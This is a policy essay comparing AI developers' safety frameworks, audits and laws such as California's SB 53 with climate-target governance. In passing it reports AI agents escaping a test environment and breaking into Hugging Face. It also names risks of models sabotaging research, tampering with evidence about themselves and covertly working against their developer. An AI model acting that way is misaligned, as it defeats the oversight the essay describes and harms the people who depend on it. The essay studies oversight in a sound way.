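Companies' emissions can be added together, but some AI risks overlap. Suppose three developers each release a model that could help a terrorist, who needs only one. The danger is probably less than three times what it would be with one model. Each developer can therefore argue that withdrawing its own model would make little difference while the other two remain available. All three can be right even though the total danger is large, so a rule that added up each developer's separate contribution would leave most of the risk unassigned.

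The boiler maker can't use quite the same argument. Its emissions are a tiny share of the world's, but they cause that share of the warming whatever other companies do. Its cuts also lower global emissions by the same amount unless customers switch to a competitor, which was the Hague judges' concern about Shell's fuel sales.

Some AI risks are more like emissions. If a developer lets AI systems do much of its internal research, one of them could sabotage the work whether or not competitors are careful. The chance of such an accident would be roughly twice as high with two careless developers as with one. A limit for each company makes more sense for these accidents than for misuse of widely available models, but someone would still have to choose the limit and estimate the probability of an accident.

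### Numerical limits on risk

Other industries have dealt with part of this problem by setting target probabilities for serious accidents. American and European rules require manufacturers of large airliners to show that a catastrophic failure is likely to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Under the risk management framework SaferAI used, an AI developer would likewise state the probability and severity of harm it is prepared to accept.

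The developer would then turn this limit into conditions it could test. For example, if a model scored above a certain level on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards would have to block a certain share of attempts to misuse it. The developer would have to show through risk modelling that these safeguards would keep the remaining danger from such a model below the limit. If it could not make the safeguards strong enough, it would pause.

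Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success. That gives one successful attack a century. If a regulator allows the release of an AI model to cause at most one extra attack every 1,000 years, the model may raise each person's chance of success by no more than a tenth, from 0.0100% to 0.0110%.

No experiment could check that directly. To detect so small a difference reliably, researchers would need more than 15 million people with the model and as many without it. They would also have to guess how many people will try and how the model will change that number. Airlines, by contrast, can learn how often parts fail from hundreds of millions of flight hours. The catastrophes that AI frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened, so there is no record from which to calculate how often they occur. Experts' estimates differ by large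 factors, and a developer that calculates its own probability has an obvious interest in a low answer.

Supporters of numerical limits reply that nuclear engineers did not have to wait for dozens of meltdowns to estimate the risk of one. The engineers estimated how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and combined the figures, and researchers can break an attack into steps in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike valves, look for ways around the safety system, and the steps of an attack may all become easier at once.

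Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, whether or not it writes down a number. Without a number, outsiders can't examine that decision. A stated limit would also make it obvious when a company loosened its standard, for example from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. That is a strong argument for publishing a limit, though doing so does not make the developer's estimate of its actual risk any more accurate.

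A rough estimate can also be enough to show that a model is over the limit. If the model raised each person's chance of success tenfold, there would be nine extra attacks a century, 90 times the limit. Even if the true increase were a tenth of that, the model would still be over the limit. Precision matters when a model is close to the limit, and the ambiguous results in biology suggest that developers may be in that position for some time. Numerical limits are therefore most useful for catching clear violations, such as releasing a very capable model with almost no safeguards.

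Developers of general-purpose AI can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires them to set criteria for accepting risk but does not fix a number. According to Pistillo, the second draft asked signatories to define levels of risk on "a fixed and comparable scale" where possible. In the final text of July 2025, each signatory defines its own levels, which must be measurable and based on model capabilities. At least one must be a level that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable under its criteria. Developers therefore have to state their criteria in advance, but they can still choose lenient ones.

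### Arguments in place of limits

Developers that can't calculate a probability can still set out their reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. For an AI model the argument usually takes one of three forms:

- the model is unable to do the dangerous thing;
- it might be able to, but safeguards would prevent the harm;
- it is unlikely to attempt harm, even if it could cause it.

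Pistillo wants developers to commit to preparing safety cases at set points in a model's development. Each case would determine which safeguards the developer builds, and weak evidence would lead to stronger safeguards. This suits a field where it is hard to predict which tests will matter next year, because developers can use the best evidence available at the time.

A safety case only works as an outside check if someone independent can reject it. In the UK, an offshore oil platform can't operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Google DeepMind's governance body, by contrast, is part of the company. Anthropic now recommends that all leading developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It also warns that AI systems may eventually carry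 out much of the research behind such arguments. Reviewers would then have to consider whether the systems had tampered with the evidence about themselves.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this kind. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Until February 2026 this implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. The rewrite that month removed the pledge:

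| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for future, more capable models | Anthropic must have them in place | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| If the required safeguards aren't ready | Use equivalent interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable models | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
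| If competitors are less careful | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Who approves a change to the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a company is under most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

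Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so crossing one did not give governments and competitors convincing evidence of danger. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. And some safeguards that more advanced models would need were beyond any single company. For example, a report Anthropic cited from RAND, a research organization, found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

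Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's, explains the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that the company's leaders thought models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the business almost as severely. He did not think a pause by Anthropic alone would make the world safer. Anthropic expected to miss its own standard, so it replaced the standard before that happened.

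He also argues that the old policy distorted the company's assessments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis from the research organization GovAI, explains the incentive. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to pay for enormously expensive safeguards or stop work, the company has a reason not to declare it. The boiler maker has a similar reason to class awkward emissions as infeasible to cut, but an outside firm at least checks the figures the boiler maker reports to SBTi.

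Anthropic's own experience partly supports making firm promises. Both the company and Karnofsky credit the old policy with the development of its classifiers, which needed help from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky argues that the policy worked because missing a public standard would have been embarrassing, not because the commitment was ironclad, and the new policy relies on the same pressure. It requires Anthropic to publish non-binding goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and to report on overall risk every three to six months. In April Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention, both of which are much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

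Some critics objected to the broken promise more than to the new policy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible, though the company had always been free to revise the text. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company must answer for breaking a promise, and for making one it was sure to break, even if breaking it was the right decision.

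Williams and Freund worried most about the lost pause pledge. Under the old policy, Anthropic risked public scrutiny if it released a model without adequate safeguards, and a pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it was costly. They didn't expect a published report calling the risk unacceptable to be as believable. They also feared that other developers would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. But existing protections stayed in place, and they had never thought a pause very likely, since the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was less careful. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

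Their point about honesty is good, and Anthropic compares well with the companies whose 2020 climate targets disappeared. It announced the change, published the old and new versions, and explained its reasons at length. But the explanation came from the company that benefited from the change, and the change didn't need an outside validator's consent. Under SBTi's rules, a company that replaces a validated target with a weaker one must get the new target validated or lose its place in the scheme. A validator might have accepted Anthropic's argument about competitors, but it could also have asked for something in return. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

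Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February without restoring the pause pledge. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers of its risk reports and to request a review. In July it committed to disclosing when it removes material from the public version of a report. It also now promises to share completely unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular security clearance.

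Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The company says that organizations able to do such reviews are not yet well established, and Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by promising to use them. Anthropic also writes in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

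## Laws and outside reviews that check AI developers against their frameworks

Even before anyone outside a company can reject its safeguards, outsiders can check whether it has the ones it promised. Similarly, the boiler maker's auditor confirms the tonnes but gives no opinion on the 20%. In a third-party compliance review, an independent party assesses whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a review could work, but sets aside whether a framework is strict enough. At least one co-author was at METR, which is on the paper's list of possible reviewers.

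### What a reviewer would examine

The big accounting firms know how to run a review and keep a client's secrets, but they know little about advanced AI. Organizations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the technology but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper. The paper therefore suggests that a company hire an accounting firm, with a model-testing organization as its subcontractor.

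They sort the evidence into four tiers. Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for biological risks before release:

- Structural evidence, such as an organization chart, would show who is in charge of the tests.
- Procedural evidence, such as an approval email, would show that this person signed off the model on a certain day.
- Operational evidence, such as staff interviews, might reveal that the testers had two days to do two weeks' work.
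- Technical evidence, such as system logs, would show whether they had tested the final model or an earlier version.

A reviewer who saw only the chart would probably find nothing wrong in any of these cases.

Reviewers also have to turn broad promises into specific items they can check. Homewood and colleagues list five sample controls for a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release, including two employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer can easily check whether the meeting took place, but the company could have all five controls and still have a safety case that was wrong.

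They offer companies three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
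| If the company has broken its framework | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in a few key areas | The same, for more areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company that chose the minimalist version of the review could fail it and truthfully announce only that it had been reviewed. SBTi's dashboard, by contrast, must show the outcome when a company's target ends.

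Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, because people work more carefully when they expect an audit and sometimes tell an auditor things they have not told their managers. Boards would also learn about problems, and competitors would get some evidence that others were being careful. That evidence matters because several developers adjust their safeguards to what their competitors do.

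The reviews would also create risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, and a reviewer at an AI developer might see details that a spy would want. Reviews take money and staff time, and a reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too lenient. Employees may withhold information, partly because a record that the company knew of a danger could be used against it in court. Most of this evidence, on both benefits and risks, comes from accounting and other industries, since almost nobody had reviewed an AI developer in this way.

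Vague promises are probably a bigger obstacle to outside checks than leaks or fees. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, and no reviewer could find a company in breach of that sentence. Homewood and colleagues would replace such wording with conditions that trigger a specific action. But a company that expects a review has a reason to make its promises vaguer, just as the boiler maker's rival would have had a reason to promise less.

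### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic and G42 had promised compliance reviews by 2025. The best-known outside reviews since then have instead checked whether Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models are convincing. METR lists three of these reviews in *Featured Research*, dated October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers have given it free access to their models.

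For the October review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For the March review, which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR saw an unredacted report.

METR's May review covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that automate AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the sample and framing of a survey in which staff described how they used the models. It also considered the questions too coarse and said its earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

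This comes closer to testing adequacy than a compliance review would, and METR showed considerable independence by publishing an unfavourable conclusion. But Anthropic's own executives still decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If SBTi Services had reached the same conclusion about a climate target, the company would have had to revise the target or go without validation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

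On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Amodei wanted the evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

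Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it had not asked to approve the full text of reports. Both companies face a real problem, because details of how a model was trained may be valuable to a competitor and also essential for judging whether the model is dangerous.

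On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR's other staff, even those who work with Anthropic on separate projects, cannot see the team's work, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms vary a great deal:

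| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice |
| Access | Like an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Narrow | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
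| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions | Needs Anthropic's approval | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR and Apollo can both tell readers how redactions have affected their work. Apollo faces a further restriction, because it cannot publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, but readers would know that something was missing without knowing what it was. This matters because a reviewer is most likely to learn from staff interviews that, for example, the testers had only two days.

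In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but makes a good case that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives assessors access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs, and Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. That is an ordinary outside study with unusually good access. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so it may still expand the arrangement.

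In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

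Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state and aren't chosen by the bank, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, some of whom have other reasons to keep the company happy. Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business with a developer should be an embedded evaluator, which would rule out Accenture.

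### Four sets of legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must write, publish and follow a framework, and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and publish a report on each new model before release. If they materially change their framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have lawfully dropped its pause pledge under SB 53 by explaining why, as it did.

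A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer promises to finish certain tests "before deployment" but lets 500 of its own staff use the model for a month while the tests continue, a court might count one violation, thirty or none. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

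SB 53 does not require an audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification, because the state receives summaries and incident reports that no independent party has to check.

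The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 as similar laws built around safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028. These audits will be the main legal test of compliance reviews in the United States, since companies in Illinois will not be able to delay a review until their records look better. But the audits will check only whether each company follows a framework it wrote itself.

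The European Union's AI Act focuses on risks rather than framework documents. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers that sign the Code of Practice send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories must also check at least once a year that their frameworks are adequate and that they are following them, and must usually have outside evaluators test their models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, 600 times the maximum for a single violation in California.

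The table places these laws on the scale of five duties used for transition plans, beside two pieces of EU climate law:

| Law | Disclose | Explain absence | Adopt | Carry out | Make adequate | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Annual audit from 2028 |
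| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | To the AI Office | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: must reduce systemic risks, but sets its own criteria for accepting them | AI Office, and usually outside evaluators |
| EU climate reporting, ESRS E1-1 | Yes | Must state whether and when it will adopt a plan | No | No | No | Limited assurance |
| EU due diligence directive, 2024 text, since repealed | Through the reporting rules | No | Yes | Yes | "Best efforts" towards 1.5°C | National supervisors, mainly on the plan's design |

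A large AI developer in California must therefore have a framework and follow it, while a large European manufacturer can report that it has no transition plan and doesn't intend to write one. Only one climate law in the table went as far as SB 53, and lawmakers removed that duty before any company had to comply. Lawmakers probably found AI frameworks easier to regulate because the rules affected few companies, most of which had already written a framework.

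The repealed climate law was stronger in one respect, because it required a company's plan to aim at a temperature goal that the company had not chosen. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk but does not specify what the thresholds should be. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks could let the AI Office object to weak safeguards even if a company had fully followed its framework, although the Office would have to make its case without an equivalent of a carbon budget.

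### False statements about a framework

SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Any company covered by the law is forbidden to mislead people about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

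That is close to the test in the Santos case, where the question was whether the company had reasonable grounds for its statements when it made them. Suppose a developer announces that it will protect its next model against theft by professional criminals. If it has a budget, a security team and a schedule but misses the deadline, it has broken its framework without misleading anyone. If it has none of these, the statement may already be unlawful when made, even if the company later hires a team and meets the deadline.

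European consumer law is stricter than SB 53 in one way, because judges consider the impression an advert leaves on the average consumer, and good faith doesn't excuse a misleading advert. SB 53 has no average-consumer test, and few consumers read safety frameworks, so a developer's general promises to build AI responsibly would be harder to challenge under SB 53.

A company that honestly describes a weak promise is safe under both kinds of law. A company that fears a climate lawsuit can also stop talking about its target, but a large developer in California has to publish a framework. Its lawyers can only make the text vaguer or remove promises the company no longer expects to keep. The law should arguably encourage removing those promises, since they mislead everyone who relies on them.

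Campaign groups brought the climate cases, but only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

### Enforcement up to November 2026

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". No fine seems to have followed, and the case shows that outsiders can do little under the law beyond complaining to the press or the attorney general.

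California's first big case grew out of an attack. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight, although it had missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

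That part of the complaint resembles a greenwashing case. OpenAI, like KLM, is accused of describing its present conduct as better than it was, and the state does not need to show that OpenAI's safeguards fell below any particular standard. The state goes further in its nuisance claim, asking a judge to decide that the danger to the public outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. That comes close to asking whether the safeguards were adequate, much as Milieudefensie asked Dutch judges to rule on the size of Shell's emissions cuts.

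In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The count could be far higher if each misleading statement, or each person it reached, were a violation. The state also wants the profits from any unlawful conduct and court orders that change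 how OpenAI works, both of which would matter much more to the company.

Four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other nonprofits, had brought a similar case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Private groups can sue under unfair competition law but not under SB 53, though they must generally show that they lost money or property themselves. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, has also opened an inquiry into AI developers.

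### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. Tom's Guide reports that they committed to independent external auditors, but CNBC describes the text as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which sounds less firm. The accord may already have had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with the four evaluators as a way of carrying it out. However, Amodei and Altman had promised embedded evaluators two weeks before the signing.

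The Accord is a voluntary promise among competitors, and it has more in common with the banks' net-zero alliance than with the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). Like the Accord, the alliance left each member to set its own targets, and members could leave by writing a letter. SBTi has public criteria, a validator who can refuse a target and a dashboard that shows who is in the scheme. A company that signed the Accord chooses its own auditor and negotiates what the auditor may see, and no independent body can withhold a label from it.

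It could become a stronger check if the companies agreed on what an auditor must be allowed to see and publish. In October, METR proposed some rules of this kind, covering private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Those rules would make audits at different companies comparable, but they would not define how much risk is too much.

### California's registry of auditors

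In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that come closer to the system of outside checks on net-zero targets. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The state must publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

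This resembles accreditation under ISO's rules, where a national body checks that verifiers are competent and impartial. A registry would have settled some of the argument about Accenture, since the state would decide what counts as independent. But accreditation works for climate claims because ISO and others have written criteria for verifiers to apply. An auditor assessing a developer's compliance with SB 53 mostly has the developer's own framework to go by. A state-certified auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed a framework that required very little of it, and the public might well take this to mean that the company's models were safe.

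Developers also don't have to use the auditors yet. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom asked state agencies whether safety frameworks should need independent verification, one of several ideas from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. On 18 November he released recommendations from a panel of four experts, who supported the requirement. They also want compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development and baseline safety standards set by the state instead of the companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

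If legislators adopted all of this, California would have criteria that the companies hadn't written, approved checkers and a penalty for failing. That would be stronger than SBTi, which companies can ignore. Officials would also have to decide what the standards should say, which no one else has managed so far. They could begin with rules about testing and security, which engineers understand fairly well, and leave the acceptable level of risk for later. SBTi worked in the opposite order, starting with an accepted pathway for emissions and then arguing about the details.

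The panel also proposes that the state consider assigning auditors to companies rather than letting companies pick their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers because they want to be invited back. SBTi's standard and ISO's draft both let companies choose their auditors. Assigning auditors would be difficult in practice because the organizations able to examine the most advanced models are few, small and mostly nonprofit. It would remove the pressure Saurous described only if the auditors also had funding that didn't depend on the companies.
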